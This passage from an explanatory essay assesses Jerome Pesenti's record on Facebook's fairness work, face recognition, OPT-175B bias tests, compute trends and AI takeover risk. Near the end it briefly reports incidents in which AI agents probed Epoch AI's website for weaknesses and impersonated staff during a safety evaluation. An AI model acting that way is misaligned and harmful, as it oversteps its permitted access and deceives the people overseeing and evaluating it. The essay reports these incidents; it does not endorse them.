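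The charge is better supported against the Responsible AI team than against the whole company. Pesenti's organisation put a lot of effort into finding hate speech and copies of debunked posts, but the ranking models could still promote whatever the filters did not recognise. Much of Hao's evidence comes from anonymous former employees, though Facebook did not identify a team with the mandate Hao said was missing. Hao attributes the priorities mainly to Zuckerberg and to worries about conservative users. Pesenti oversaw the Responsible AI team, but the article is weak evidence about Pesenti's own judgement.

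In the article's most damaging story, a former researcher told Hao that staff under Joel Kaplan, Facebook's head of public policy, blocked a model for detecting medical misinformation because they wanted such models to affect conservatives no more than liberals. Under the Fairness Flow guidelines, by contrast, a fair model flags more of one side's posts if that side posts more misinformation. The same reasoning applies in the chemotherapy example. A spokesperson for Kaplan's team denied any pattern of such interference, and the magazine corrected a line suggesting that Kaplan had used Fairness Flow. Many of the incidents happened before Facebook adopted the tool, but nobody enforced its guidelines, so adopting it earlier would not have prevented them.

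### The end of Face Recognition on Facebook

Facebook's largest step in these years was to shut down its face recognition system. On 2 November 2021, in *An Update On Our Use of Face Recognition*, Pesenti announced that the social network would stop recognising people in photos and videos and would delete more than a billion templates, the stored descriptions of faces that the software matched against new pictures. More than a third of daily users had opted in, about 640 million people according to *Facebook to shut down face-recognition system, delete data* (O'Brien and Ortutay, 2021).

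Pesenti gave two reasons, growing public concern and the lack of clear rules from regulators. In the announcement, he did not mention the technology's errors on darker skin or Facebook's legal troubles. Earlier that year the company had agreed to pay $650 million to settle a lawsuit under an Illinois privacy law, and its face scanning had contributed to a $5 billion federal fine in 2019. These costs probably influenced the decision.

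When Facebook shut down its face recognition system, blind users lost the names in its automatic image descriptions, which had identified people in about 4% of photos. The descriptions still gave the number of people in a photo. Pesenti called this a difficult trade-off.

Pesenti wrote that Meta would keep working on narrower uses of facial recognition, such as verifying someone's identity or letting people back into a locked account, and saw promise in recognition that runs entirely on a person's device. O'Brien and Ortutay reported that the company did not immediately say how people could verify the deletion, or what would happen to the underlying software. A company that deletes its templates but keeps the photos and the software can make new ones. The privacy group EPIC (2021) had complained to regulators about the system in 2011 and 2018, and its senior counsel called the shutdown "far,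 far too late".

By 2026 Meta was working on face recognition for smart glasses. On 4 June WIRED reported that the glasses' app contained code for an unreleased feature called NameTag, apparently designed to identify people the wearer looks at (summarised in Campbell (2026), *Wired found code for an unreleased facial recognition feature*). The feature did not appear to be switched on, and Meta said it was only exploring the idea, but Horne (2026) reported in *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* that core parts had been in the app since January. Constantin (2026) wrote in *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* that the code was on about 50 million phones. Meta had removed it by 8 June, and Quintin and Alajaji (2026) of the Electronic Frontier Foundation credited public outcry for the removal in *VICTORY*. In August Cox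 (2026) described in *Meta Patents AI Glasses to Use Facial Recognition to Identify People* a new Meta patent for a system that would recognise the guests at a dinner party and edit a highlight reel of the evening.

Pesenti had described the 2021 decision as a company-wide move away from broad identification and promised that Meta would be public about any future uses. Meta acted inconsistently with that promise when it put dormant code on millions of phones and left journalists to find it. However, it never launched NameTag in that app, and the patent does not show that it released a product.

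### OPT-175B and the standard set for OpenAI

In May 2022, a month before Pesenti left, Meta released its own language model, built to match GPT-3 in size and performance. In *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) ran several bias tests on both models.

| Test | Better score | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs: preference for stereotyped sentences | Lower | 67.2 | 69.5 |
| StereoSet: preference for stereotypes | Lower | 60.8 | 59.9 |
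| StereoSet: combined score for bias and language ability | Higher | 60.8 | 60.0 |
| Detecting hate speech, with no examples given | Higher | 0.628 | 0.667 |
| Detecting hate speech, with a few examples and three possible answers | Higher | 0.672 | 0.812 |

CrowS-Pairs tests a model for bias using pairs of sentences in which one fits a stereotype and the other doesn't. OPT-175B showed more bias than GPT-3 in seven of the nine categories, including gender and race. It showed less on religion and tied on disability. To test for toxicity, the researchers had each model write 25 continuations for each of 10,000 openings. OPT-175B was more likely than GPT-3 to produce toxic text, and both models did so more often when the opening was more toxic.

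Zhang and colleagues suspected that unmoderated social media text was the cause, since Reddit was a main source of the model's training data. This would also explain why the model was better at recognising hate speech. The comparison with GPT-3 is imperfect because the researchers used it through OpenAI's paid service, which may have added its own safety controls.

The researchers knew of many ways to reduce toxicity but chose to use none of them because they wanted to replicate GPT-3. They wrote that the technology was "premature for commercial deployment", and the release terms reflected that. Even the smallest version came under the licence, which ScanCode LicenseDB's *OPT-175B License 2022* classes as non-commercial. Researchers had to apply for the full model, and Meta screened each request by hand, favouring applicants with publications, an institutional email address and a detailed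 plan. Meta barred military researchers and people working with biometric or surveillance data, according to *GPT-Free*.

Pesenti had asked OpenAI for more progress on responsible AI before anyone put text generators into production. Meta acted consistently with that request when it measured and published OPT-175B's faults and prohibited commercial use, but it did not make the progress he had asked for. Its researchers chose Reddit as a source and got a model that was slightly more biased than GPT-3 on most of these measures. That is defensible in a replication meant for study, but it suggests that choosing a model's sources well was harder than Pesenti's posts had implied.

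Meta did worse with the systems it already had in production. Pesenti's demand was about text generators, but his reason was that a biased system does more harm once many people depend on it. That applies even more strongly to models that rank and remove posts for billions of users. In 2021, fairness tests for those models were optional. OpenAI had at least published GPT-3's bias results before Pesenti complained about them, but Facebook's researchers illustrated their published method with imaginary patients and posts and gave no results for any Facebook system.

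## What did Pesenti say about compute, human-level AI and AI risk, and has it held up?

At a VentureBeat conference in July 2019, Pesenti said the growing need for compute, the calculation that goes into training a system, was "keeping me up at night". He cited an estimate that the compute behind leading systems had grown tenfold every year since 2012, and said companies like Facebook and Google were already reaching the most they could afford for a single experiment. He expected more compute to keep producing gains, but more slowly, because a tenfold rise every year was "just not possible". He said researchers would have to get more out of their hardware and software.

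In this argument, Pesenti was right that tenfold growth had to stop, but badly wrong to claim that the big companies couldn't pay for much more.

### Where the tenfold figure came from

The estimate came from *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, which OpenAI published in May 2018. It covers well-known systems from AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, to AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that Google's DeepMind announced in 2017.

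Where a paper gave enough detail, OpenAI's researchers counted the additions and multiplications needed for one training example and multiplied by the number of examples and passes. Otherwise they worked from the hardware. AlexNet's developers had trained it for about five and a half days on two graphics chips, each with a peak speed of 0.00158 petaflop/s (one petaflop/s is 10¹⁵ operations a second). If the chips ran at a third of that speed, the total was

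2 × 0.00158 × 5.5 × 0.33 ≈ 0.006 petaflop/s-days

Counting the operations directly gave nearly the same result. AlphaGo Zero used about 300,000 times as much compute, which implied a doubling every 3.4 months, or slightly more than tenfold growth a year.

AlphaGo Zero is a poor endpoint for a compute trend because it spent most of its compute simulating games. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, later left it and a sister program out of one calculation because they "single-handedly warp the trend". OpenAI's figures put AlphaGo Zero at around 1.5 × 10²³ operations, and Epoch AI puts GPT-3 at 3 × 10²³. GPT-3 therefore used only about twice as much compute two and a half years later, when tenfold annual growth would have meant nearly 400 times as much. The rate of growth that worried Pesenti had probably already ended.

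VentureBeat's example of a cheaper approach was Pluribus, a program from FAIR and Carnegie Mellon University that could compete with world-class poker players after training on $150 of cloud computing. Pluribus shows that a clever algorithm can replace a lot of compute on one well-defined game. It is weaker evidence about language models, which have to learn a little about everything people write about.

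OpenAI's own list of results that needed little compute included a better example, the original Transformer. It took 0.089 petaflop/s-days to train, about a twenty-thousandth of AlphaGo Zero's total. But the Transformer also made heavy spending on compute more worthwhile, and researchers then used it to build enormously expensive models.

### Five years of growth

Suppose a company's largest training run uses $5 million of hardware, in line with OpenAI's estimate for 2018, and a dollar buys 49% more computing power each year, the rate Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives for the period since 2023. After five years a dollar buys 1.49⁵ ≈ 7.3 times as much, and the hardware bill for the largest run depends on how fast the compute it uses has grown.

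| Growth in compute per year | Compute after five years | Hardware bill after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 10× | 100,000× | $68 billion |
| 5× | 3,125× | $2.1 billion |
| 4× | 1,024× | $700 million |

Pesenti was plainly right that costs could not keep rising tenfold a year. Two more years at that rate would bring the cost to about $3 trillion, three times OpenAI's figure for the world's annual hardware spending.

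Growth in compute did slow. Epoch AI found that compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024. For the ten largest models at any time, growth fell to about 4.2-fold a year after 2018. Google's Gemini Ultra of December 2023 used roughly 170 times as much compute as GPT-3, which is close to the 140 times that fourfold annual growth would have produced and far below the nearly 4,000 times from tenfold growth.

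Epoch AI tentatively attributes the slowdown to early experiments having been small compared with the computing power already available, which let them grow very fast until they needed large dedicated clusters. If so, money may not have been the cause. According to Epoch AI's November 2026 figures, the computing power used for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, although it has little data on closed models after early 2025.

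### The affordable ceiling

In 2018 OpenAI believed the largest training runs used hardware that cost less than $10 million to buy. Epoch AI estimates that Musk's company xAI spent $490 million training Grok 4, a 2025 model. The estimate is based on 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips at about $2 an hour. It could be far off because xAI's public statements are vague, but no plausible correction would bring it near $10 million.

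A single training run is also a small part of what a lab spends on research compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and that only about a tenth of it went to the final training of models it released. The rest went to experiments and other research.

Spending has risen steeply since then. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Meta expects capital spending of $135–145 billion in 2026, according to Gerut's *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (2026). Infrastructure spending across the technology industry was $404 billion in 2025, and S&P Global's Melissa Otto expected it to reach $790 billion in 2026. These totals include data centres that run models for customers or rank posts, so they overstate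 the cost of research. Even so, the companies were far from their spending limit in 2019.

How much a company can afford to spend on an experiment depends on how much it expects to earn from the result. In 2019 no important product relied on large language models. OpenAI had already seen that this could change, since most neural-network computing then went to running models rather than training them, and companies could switch existing chips to training if they had enough reason to. Companies have since found a reason, and Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* attributes most of the growth in training compute since 2010 to increased spending.

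Pesenti took part in this himself. Just before he left, Meta switched on what he called one of the biggest superclusters in existence. In December 2022 he told Weights & Biases that it was "staggeringly expensive", but would not give the price. He worried that universities could not keep up, but did not see how to avoid the expense "given how well it works". He also recalled Meta's systems getting about ten times bigger every year. He was speaking loosely about AI in production, but tenfold growth a year is the pace he had called impossible.

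Pesenti's argument that growth in compute will hit a limit may still hold, though the limit would be vastly higher. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic had 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025 and were adding to it faster than the industry as a whole. If they start with 20% and grow a third faster than world supply, they will hold about 80% within five years. Once they can no longer grow by taking a larger share, fourfold annual growth would require total spending to more than double every year, from a base of perhaps $1 trillion. Only an AI-driven economic boom could pay for that.

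Meta already shows some financial strain, with free cash flow (the money left after its investments) of negative $2.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026. But Epoch AI thought in August that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth at the leading labs.

### Cheaper AI and bigger bills

Pesenti's call for efficiency has held up better. Roodman and Bye (2026) report in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer OpenAI model did as well for $0.0004 a question.

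The 13-fold figure is for running models, not training them, and it is an average of widely varying rates. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an earlier study in which the cost of a correct answer fell about 24-fold a year on one mathematics test and threefold on another. Competition may also explain some of the drop. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up.

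None of this has cut total spending. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that usage was growing faster than costs were falling. This is an example of the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently leads people to consume more of it. If the price falls to a thirteenth of what it was and people use twenty times as much, they spend about 50% more. Pesenti was right to expect big efficiency gains, but they have supplemented brute force rather than replaced it.

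By 2022 Pesenti had also learned that efficiency gains in hardware could come slowly. He said a specialised chip might take five years to bring out, while the networks it was designed for could change completely in three. He had put money into potential rivals to Nvidia but still considered its graphics chips the best choice, because they were flexible and had excellent software. Google's specialised chips, called TPUs, have since become a much bigger business. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Broadcom's shipments of them at roughly 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026.

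### The exchange with Musk

In May 2020 CNBC reported that several anonymous AI researchers disapproved of how Elon Musk talked about AI. Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, had warned that AI could threaten humanity's existence and had put the chance of making it safe at 5 to 10%. Pesenti wrote on Twitter that Musk "has no idea what he is talking about". He added that there was no such thing as AGI (artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks) and that "we are nowhere near matching human intelligence".

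Musk replied, "Facebook sucks". Smith (2020), in *Elon Musk tweets 'Facebook sucks' at company's Head of AI after criticism*, reported that Pesenti called his post a personal opinion but said that LeCun and others at the company agreed. LeCun pointed out that Tesla's engineers needed Facebook's PyTorch.

Pesenti explained himself better in a follow-up on 13 May, which The Next Web (2020) reproduced. He called AGI "a meaningless concept" and objected to Musk's claim that it would arrive very quickly. He accepted that AI carried many risks, but said Musk's talk of "machines taking over" distracted people from real issues such as fairness.

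In 2022 Pesenti said he rejected the term AGI because intelligence is by definition never general. He had a point, since every person and program is much better at some things than others. But most people who say AGI mean AI that can do roughly what humans can, and Pesenti relied on that idea himself when he said how far away human intelligence was. Dropping the term doesn't remove the risk either. A system that outperformed people at breaking into computers and persuading officials could be very dangerous even if it was bad at many other tasks.

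### Fairness or takeover first?

The case for putting fairness first is stronger than Pesenti could fit into a tweet. In 2020 biased systems were already hurting people. Researchers could count those affected, find the cause (as they did with the healthcare algorithm that treated low spending as a sign of good health) and test whether a fix worked. Nobody could do that for a machine takeover because no system capable of one existed, so early work on it might well have been useless. Executives and legislators also have limited attention, and a company may prefer them to worry about a distant superintelligence rather than the product it sells now.

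Meta's later troubles lend this some support. Gerut reported that in 2026 the company took a charge of about $10 billion over a settlement with state attorneys general on youth safety. That dispute was about teenagers' mental health, not fairness, but the alleged harm came from ordinary products people already used.

The reply is that the harm people can measure today may not be the larger one. A bank can withdraw a biased lending model and try again, but people who lost control of a much more capable system might not get that chance. Some of the work therefore has to come before the evidence is complete. Even someone who gave an AI takeover only a 1% chance would have good reason to want people working to prevent it.

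The word "distracting" also implies that the two kinds of work compete. Priorities sometimes do. After an investigation, MIT Technology Review accused Facebook of letting work on bias crowd out work on misinformation, so fairness work can be a distraction too. But the two kinds of work also overlap a lot. In 2022 Pesenti's first complaint about large models was that developers could not control them, which is a mild form of the worry about AI takeover.

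That worry is less abstract now than it was in 2020. In November 2026 Epoch AI described three incidents from the previous month in which AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, probed its website for weaknesses and impersonated staff during another organisation's safety evaluation. The agents reached no private data and came nowhere near taking over anything, but GPT-3 could not have done what they did.

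David Krueger, an AI researcher, told Canadian MPs that within a few years AI would be an "extremely competitive replacement for most human labour", according to openparliament.ca. He said investors were betting on the possibility of something like superintelligence. He also feared that employers would replace competent people with less competent AI just because it was cheaper. That harm fits neither side of Pesenti's contrast, since it need not single out any group or involve a takeover.

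Pesenti had good reason to work on fairness in 2020, since Facebook's models ranked posts for billions of people. His case for dismissing the risk of AI takeover was much weaker, and it depended heavily on human-level AI being very far off.

### "1% done"

In December 2022, a month after ChatGPT came out, Pesenti put himself "squarely in the middle" between Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of large neural networks, and the enthusiasts for AGI. He told Weights & Biases that Transformers and scale were both working "amazingly well", and that a year earlier he would not have predicted so much progress. But he repeated a saying from his time at Meta, that the field was "1% done" on the way to human intelligence. He thought each advance showed how much more there was to do.

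Nobody can measure a percentage like that, and how discouraging it is depends on how progress works. If the field adds a fixed amount each year, reaching 1% after several decades means thousands of years remain, but if ability keeps doubling, 1% becomes 100% in fewer than seven doublings. Steady doubling is too simple a model, because ability doesn't rise in proportion to compute. Still, Pesenti had spent years watching exponential growth and seems not to have considered that possibility here.

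By late 2026 the figure looks far too low. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, 25% of new mathematics preprints in August acknowledged the use of AI, up from 4% in April, and 6% credited it with a substantial research contribution. Pesenti is still right that the job is unfinished. In November, Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work, a test hardly anyone would have thought worth running on the models of 2022. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

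Pesenti was more dismissive about programming. His interviewer, Lukas Biewald, could hardly believe how well AI wrote code, but Pesenti called this "super overstated". He compared Codex, OpenAI's coding model, to the auto-complete that finishes sentences in an email. He argued that code that is 99% accurate may be worse than none, because finding the bug can be harder than writing the program from scratch. The arithmetic supports him, because if each line has an independent 99% chance of being right, a hundred-line program has only a 37% chance of containing no mistakes.

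That was a fair description of a tool that only suggests code. Coding agents also run the code, read the error messages and try again, so a mistake in the first draft matters much less. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month.

Pesenti also said there was "no way" such tools would put developers out of work. The growth in spending doesn't show whether he was right, because a company can buy more agents and still keep its programmers. He said he would change his mind about coding models if a system could guarantee accurate code, which would be "a complete revolution". Coding agents became far more than auto-complete without offering that guarantee. Most software still lacks it, because ordinary tests catch many bugs but can't prove that none remain.
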